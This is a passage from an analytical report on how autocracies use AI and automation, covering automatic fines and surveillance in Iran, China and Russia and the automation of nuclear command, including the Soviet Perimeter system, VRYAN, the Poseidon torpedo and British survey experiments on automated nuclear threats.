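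If this is accurate, Iran has delegated some punishments at the highest of the four levels, where the system acts alone. But The Insider covers the subject in one short paragraph and gives no source. "Without direct police involvement" might mean only that no patrol stops the woman, while an official still approves the fine. Iran has also used drones to look for women without headscarves, but neither account explains who reviews the footage.

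Fear of unrest may have encouraged Iran's leaders to replace officers with automatic fines. An officer who forces a woman into a van can set off a national uprising, while a fine sent remotely gives bystanders nothing to film. Money could explain the change just as well, since cameras can cover more streets than patrols at lower cost, and the fines bring in revenue.

The cameras didn't stop women from defying the rules or prevent the uprising of January 2026, when millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence. Its forces used live ammunition, it brought in foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

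The regime relied on armed people in its worst crisis. It may have brought in foreign fighters, who have fewer ties to the crowds they face, because it doubted that Iranian forces would shoot, or it may simply have needed more men. Iran probably had no machines that could have taken their place, so its use of people isn't evidence that its leaders preferred people to machines.

Neither account describes how Iran's security forces used AI during the uprising or in the wars of 2025 and 2026. The cameras might have helped them find protesters afterwards, as cameras did in Moscow, but that is a guess.

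### Type of punishment and type of regime

In these cases, how much the software could do alone depended heavily on the punishment.

| Punishment | Place | What it took to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Detention in a camp | Xinjiang | Officials evaluated the person and police took them away |
| Detention before a possible protest | Moscow | A police officer stopped the passenger |
| Travel restriction | China, under the health code | A change in the colour of the person's code |
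| Fine or blocked bank account | Iran, if The Insider is right | A change in a database |
| Shooting protesters | Iran | Armed men, including foreign militias |

Automation went furthest where the punishment was a change in a computer record, such as a blocked bank account, because no officer had to carry it out in person. Such systems are also fairly safe for the ruler, since officials can cancel a mistaken fine and nobody can use a payment system to seize power by force. Automatic fines are therefore weak evidence that an insecure regime would trust machines with weapons.

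China, Russia and Iran have very different resources, which complicates any claim about regime types. Only China has the computing power and data to build a complete surveillance system on its own. Sanctions force Russia to import chips through semi-legal channels at a premium, according to The Insider, and Iran relies on foreign technology such as the Russian face-recognition program FindFace. If Russia has automated less than China, the reason could be scarce chips and poor contractors rather than Putin's view of the risks.

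The threats also differed. Chinese officials in Xinjiang were policing a minority, Russian police were dealing with scattered opponents of a war, and Iran's rulers faced a national uprising. A party regime in Iran's position might also have had protesters shot, as China's leaders did in 1989.

Other countries make the pattern less clear. The Insider reports that Belarus, another regime built around one man, connects more than 13,000 cameras to its security service's databases and has used AI to find people in old footage of protests. Turkey, where opposition parties still win elections, used face recognition to identify and detain about 2,000 protesters and journalists after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor.

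Sania and colleagues found the features that make AI systems useful for repression in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected the two to differ. They chose six systems with enough English-language information available, so their study can't show how common these features are in either type of regime. They found especially little information about oversight and safeguards for the Xinjiang platform and Sfera, which makes it hard to compare how much human review remains in China and Russia.

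China fits the earlier prediction that party regimes would make wider use of systems that inform and recommend, but the reason could also be that China can afford more of them. The evidence from Moscow doesn't support the prediction that personalist rulers would be quicker to let machines act alone, since police there still made every documented arrest. Putin may be willing to go further but held back by technical problems, so the prediction may still be right. The Iranian fines may be the clearest case in the three countries of machines taking over decisions, but Iran's regime fits neither type.

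## Foreign threat and the automation of nuclear command

Nuclear command is the chain of people, rules and equipment that warns a government of a nuclear attack and carries its launch orders to the weapons. Mistakes in it can do far more harm than policing mistakes such as wrongly freezing a bank account, because nobody can undo a nuclear strike. A government that hands part of this chain to a machine must therefore greatly fear leaving that part to people.

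An autocracy threatened from abroad fears an attack that kills its leaders, or cuts them off from their forces, before they can order retaliation. Strategists call this decapitation. Decades before modern AI, governments guarded against it by automating parts of nuclear command with computers that followed fixed rules. Secrecy leaves large gaps in the historical record, but the record does include systems that a frightened autocracy built.

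### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that a state will accept more risk from automation the less sure it is of its second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that could lose its whole arsenal in an hour may automate its early warning, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, or let a machine make part of the launch decision. Faster or more independent machines offer little benefit to a state whose submarines would survive any attack, and they still carry the risk of an accident.

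Suppose, to use invented figures, that a government with vulnerable missiles sees a 1 per cent chance each year of a surprise attack meant to destroy them. It believes automatic retaliation would deter most such attacks and cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. If it considers an accidental war as bad as an attack, it should accept automation as long as the yearly risk of an accidental launch is below about 0.9 per cent. A government with secure submarines might start from a 0.01 per cent chance of attack. The same proportional reduction would then justify an accident risk of only about 0.009 per cent, a hundred times less.

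The vulnerable government would be accepting a risk of 0.9 per cent a year, which adds up to about 24 per cent over 30 years. It may also build a worse system than a secure government would, because it has fewer sensors to confirm an attack and less time to test the software. Like the insecure rulers in the earlier survival calculation, it could be both more willing to risk disaster and more likely to suffer one.

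Horowitz restates the claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and applies it to particular countries. Russia has weaker conventional forces than the United States and may therefore rely on its nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict, which could explain its interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. North Korea and even Pakistan might also find automation relatively tempting because they see their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable. ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* includes a similar argument that Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated nuclear chain of command.

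Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence so far to test these predictions. He also doubts that even states at risk of a decapitation strike would fully automate their early-warning systems, since armed forces increasingly understand how algorithms fail and want full control over their most destructive weapons.

A vulnerable state can also protect its arsenal by building more warheads, hiding its missiles on trucks or sending them to sea. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that China had roughly 600 warheads in 2026 and is on course for around 1,500 by 2035. If the extra warheads make China more confident that it could retaliate, it will have less reason to automate. The temptation to automate should therefore be strongest for a vulnerable government that can't afford these alternatives, which describes North Korea better than China.

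A wargame designed by a researcher named Schneider provides some evidence that fear of decapitation makes people want automation. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that in many games, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted algorithms alone to decide on a nuclear counterstrike. Other players gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites. The games were short, and players rarely explained how their automated system would work. They also had no regime or family to lose, so the result is better evidence of people's first impulse than of what a government would do after months of argument.

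### Fear of a coup and fear of decapitation

Nuclear automation might also appeal to a ruler who fears his own officers. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime worried about a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could keep control of them. In his later article, Horowitz applies his general argument about distrustful autocrats to nuclear weapons, adding that an autocrat would want to reduce the risk of soldiers disobeying a launch order because they secretly oppose him.

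However, a ruler who fears his officers wants a system that can't launch without him, while one who fears a foreign strike wants a system that can launch after he is dead. If every order has to come from the ruler's office, an enemy can disable the whole arsenal by destroying that office, but if other people can launch without him, one of them might do so, or threaten to, while he is still alive.

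One-man rule should make this conflict worse. A ruling party can name several leaders to hold launch authority in succession, though a strike on the capital might kill them all. If a personalist ruler names a successor to control his nuclear weapons, his rivals learn whose support to seek. He could address this by having a machine pass on his authority only when it has evidence that he is gone.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

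The Soviet Union developed a system, officially called Perimeter and also known as Dead Hand, that worked roughly this way. It appeared about two decades after the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday machine retaliates automatically. The table follows Horowitz and colleagues' account, which is based largely on interviews with former Soviet officers.

| Step | What happened | Who or what decided |
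|---|---|---|
| Activation | The authorities switched the system on in a crisis | People |
| Detection | Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | Machine |
| Check | After detecting an explosion, the system looked for communications with the General Staff, the headquarters of the armed forces | Machine |
| Delay | The system waited for a set period, from about 15 minutes to an hour, for an order to halt | Machine, unless people objected |
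| Transfer | Launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker | Machine |
| Launch | The officers fired communication rockets | People |
| Transmission | The rockets flew over Soviet territory and sent launch codes down to the missile silos | Machine |

The machine therefore transferred the authority to launch, but people still decided whether to use it. This transfer was at the third of the four levels of delegation, because it went ahead unless the General Staff stopped it. The officers in the bunker could prevent a launch by doing nothing, but the system bypassed all the commanders who would normally stand between them and the leadership.

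Requiring several conditions protects against error only if the conditions fail independently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that during a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of the sensors wrongly reporting an explosion and a 1 in 100 chance of the communications failing. If the failures are unrelated, they should coincide in one crisis in 100,000. But if a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident near the General Staff's communications centre, it would have met both conditions at once without any American attack. Only the officers could then have prevented a nuclear war, and they would have had little information from outside the system.

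People with the final say don't always use it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. They had the authority to hold fire but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army researchers found that such crews had in effect handed control to the machine. The officers in the Soviet bunker would have had even less reason to doubt their system, because the silence from Moscow would have seemed to confirm that it was right.

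The accounts of Perimeter disagree on several points:

- **Whether it entered service.** Some former Soviet officials said that the state studied and perhaps developed a dead-hand system but never deployed it. They may have meant a fully automatic version. Others said that Perimeter was active but were vague about how much of it was automatic.
- **Who fired the rockets.** Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) agrees that people did, and puts three officers in the bunker. In the version that Horowitz gave in 2026, the system itself fires the rockets, which tell watch commanders to launch. The last people in the chain would then be receiving an order instead of making a decision.
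- **Whether it still exists.** The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists mentions reports that it is still in place, but nobody outside the Russian government can easily check them.

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation, even though an enemy can't be deterred by something it doesn't know about. Former officers explained that the purpose was to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning may feel he has to fire his missiles before he loses them. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, though it also added new ways for a launch to go wrong.

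### What a party regime was willing to automate

The Soviet Union was a party-based regime whose leaders increasingly feared the United States from the late 1970s. Perimeter fits the claim that such fear makes a state accept riskier automation. The leaders were willing to let a machine determine that they were gone, but on most accounts they left the final launch decision to people, even under the threat of annihilation.

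This is consistent with the earlier prediction that members of a ruling party will resist machines that replace them. Perimeter was off in normal times and would take over only if the General Staff stopped communicating, so nobody lost his job or influence to it while he was alive. A committee that would have refused to share power with a machine in peacetime could therefore accept this one.

Governments that trust their officers can delegate launch authority instead. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated it to others in various circumstances. A leader who fears a coup can't safely do that, because the officers would hold the authority while he was still alive. Perimeter also relied on officers, but they had no authority until the machine detected an explosion and lost contact with the General Staff. This may have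 made it attractive to a party that watched its army closely, although there is no direct evidence that distrust of officers was a motive.

The United States also automated part of its chain of command. From 1968, a computer system could transmit a launch order to American forces even if an attack destroyed the command centres after a person had started the process. Perimeter, by contrast, could transfer authority when nobody had given any order. Still, both countries used machines to protect their ability to retaliate after an attack on their leadership, which suggests that the foreign threat mattered at least as much as the type of regime. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States should build its own dead hand.

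### Warnings that frightened leaders want to hear

A system that can't launch weapons can still make nuclear war more likely. Soviet leaders had the KGB, their main intelligence service, develop a computer program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The program had no control over weapons, but it compared the strength of the two superpowers and was supposed to show the leaders when they would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority.

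Horowitz and colleagues describe how VRYAN made its users more afraid. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched Soviet leaders' belief that the United States wanted to be able to strike first. The program turned these reports into numbers that supported the belief, and the leaders, many of them trained as engineers, may have trusted the numbers more than other advice. In 1983 the leaders reportedly put forces on higher alert because they feared a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a real attack. The Chinese army's planning software could have the same weakness if officers hide the true state of their units.

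Also in 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, put the chance of a real attack at about even, but he reported a malfunction to his superiors because of what he called a "funny feeling" in his gut. People who want to keep humans in nuclear command often cite him. An autocrat who worries about disobedience might draw the opposite lesson, because if the attack had been real, Petrov's judgement could have deprived the leadership of its chance to respond.

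Governments that doubt their second-strike capability have more reason to fear a missed attack than a false alarm. According to research by Lora Saalman that Horowitz and colleagues cite, Chinese officials worry most that their early warning would miss an attack, while American officials worry most that theirs would report one that isn't happening. China, a party-based regime, has invested in AI decision aids partly for this reason. It is responding to foreign threat by automating more of the warning, but the systems still only inform people or recommend what to do.

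### The Poseidon torpedo

Russia's clearest move towards uncrewed nuclear weapons is Poseidon, formerly called Status-6, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a very large warhead across an ocean. Putin confirmed in March 2018 that Russia was developing it and presented it as a response to American missile defences, which Russian leaders fear could one day stop a retaliatory strike. That explanation fits the second-strike argument well, and nothing in the public record connects the weapon with fear of a coup.

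It is less clear that Poseidon would make important decisions. A Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects its route planning to be simple for the sake of reliability. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target. If it cannot, people would decide whether to launch it and where to send it, as they do with a missile.

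Poseidon differs from a missile mainly in how long it travels without anyone aboard. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 from near Bear Island in the Barents Sea. The two governments might agree to stop fighting in that time, but Russia might be unable to call the weapon back, because radio works badly under water. A recall link would also give an enemy a possible way to hijack the torpedo, but without one Russia could not stop it.

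In theory, Poseidon could also wait near an enemy coast for years. That would be a bigger step toward automation than a single launch, because the crewless weapon would patrol in peacetime with only a communications link and its own software to prevent an accident. The American air force has been more cautious. In 2016 the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions.

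Poseidon's status was still uncertain in 2026. Horowitz noted disagreement about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. In August, Schwartz and Horowitz listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was still developing. Even a working Poseidon would add little to Russia's second-strike capability, because it can threaten ports and fleets but not inland command centres or missile fields.

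### Whether automated threats would work

Besides defending himself, a ruler might automate nuclear command to frighten an opponent. A threat of nuclear attack against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. A computer would take that retaliation into account only if someone programmed it to. A ruler who hands it the decision might therefore convince an opponent that he can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away his steering wheel.

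*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea with survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that in 2030 Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin controls the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the threat is real.

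Participants then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether they supported crossing it. The first public survey stated explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. The second public survey and the survey of Members of Parliament (MPs) left that sentence out. Members of the public compared only one of these versions with a vaguer threat, while the MPs read both.

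| Sample | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did automation reduce support for crossing the red line? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Opposition was higher, but not by a statistically significant amount |
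| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No: average estimates of 39.1 and 38.5 per cent | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

The results for MPs are odd, because automation made them more willing to back down but did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. An MP might also find it easier to defend backing down from such an unusual threat. Neither explanation has been tested, and 9 per cent of 117 people is only about ten MPs.

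Automation changed a minority of minds, even among the public. In the first survey, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing the red line, depending on the version. Members of the public also thought an accidental nuclear launch was over 13 percentage points more likely when a machine was in control, whereas the MPs saw no significant difference.

These opinions come from people in a single democracy who were the targets of a threat, so they can't show whether Putin, his generals or any other autocrat would hand over the decision. The experiments also removed a serious difficulty by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this, because it would not want to show its code to the enemy and it could gain from bluffing. If it had automated the launch but nobody believed it, it would have taken on all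 the danger without making its threat more credible.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that such a claim may be more credible from an autocracy known to distrust its army. If so, a ruler's reputation for fearing his officers could help him threaten foreigners, because they would find it plausible that he had given the decision to a machine. The surveys didn't test this, because they didn't vary the type of regime or its relations with its army. A leader losing a war might also take the risk because he expects defeat to end his rule anyway.

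### Why leaders may refuse

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are the least inclined to let anyone or anything decide for them. China's Chairman Responsibility System reserves nuclear launch authority for Xi. The article also argues that AI would have no data from real nuclear wars to learn from, and that it is less useful to armed forces against large, preselected targets than in a fast conventional war.

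The article also points out that none of the more than 9,000 AI-related requests in the study of Chinese military procurement concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence because the study excluded classified documents, where such a project would most likely appear. The argument from leaders' self-interest is stronger. A ruler who has spent years taking control of his army has little reason to let a computer start a war that would kill him.

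Perimeter shows the limit of that argument. It provided for a time when the leader could no longer make a decision, and left the decision to him until then. A ruler who would never let a machine overrule him might still want one to retaliate if he were killed, especially if he believed this would let him stay calm in a crisis.

Leaders can also formally keep the decision while losing most of their influence over it. AI Frontiers estimates that they have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to under ten minutes. A ruler with six minutes left would have to rely almost entirely on his warning system. He would still give the order, so under this report's definitions the system would count only as informing him or recommending a response.

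### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. France and Britain have made similar commitments, but Russia has not, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. This pattern roughly fits the second-strike argument, since Horowitz expects states to be less willing to rule out automatic launch if they doubt their ability to retaliate. It doesn't separate autocracies from democracies, because China has made the commitment along with the three Western powers.

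China and the United States may have given up little by making the promise. AI Frontiers argues that they agreed so easily because neither leader would have considered letting AI launch nuclear weapons anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz call the understanding informal and think even a formal ban would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that governments have no agreed definitions or means of accountability for keeping a "human in the loop". If the phrase only means that a person must approve a launch, Perimeter would qualify on most accounts, because officers in a bunker had to fire the rockets. The 2022 American policy went further by promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which also covers the advice he receives.

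Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

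Bessent's version would cover much more than nuclear weapons. It could restrict conventional drones that have to act alone when an enemy jams their link to headquarters. Both countries' armed forces are developing autonomous weapons, which may help explain why neither government put the broader promise in writing.
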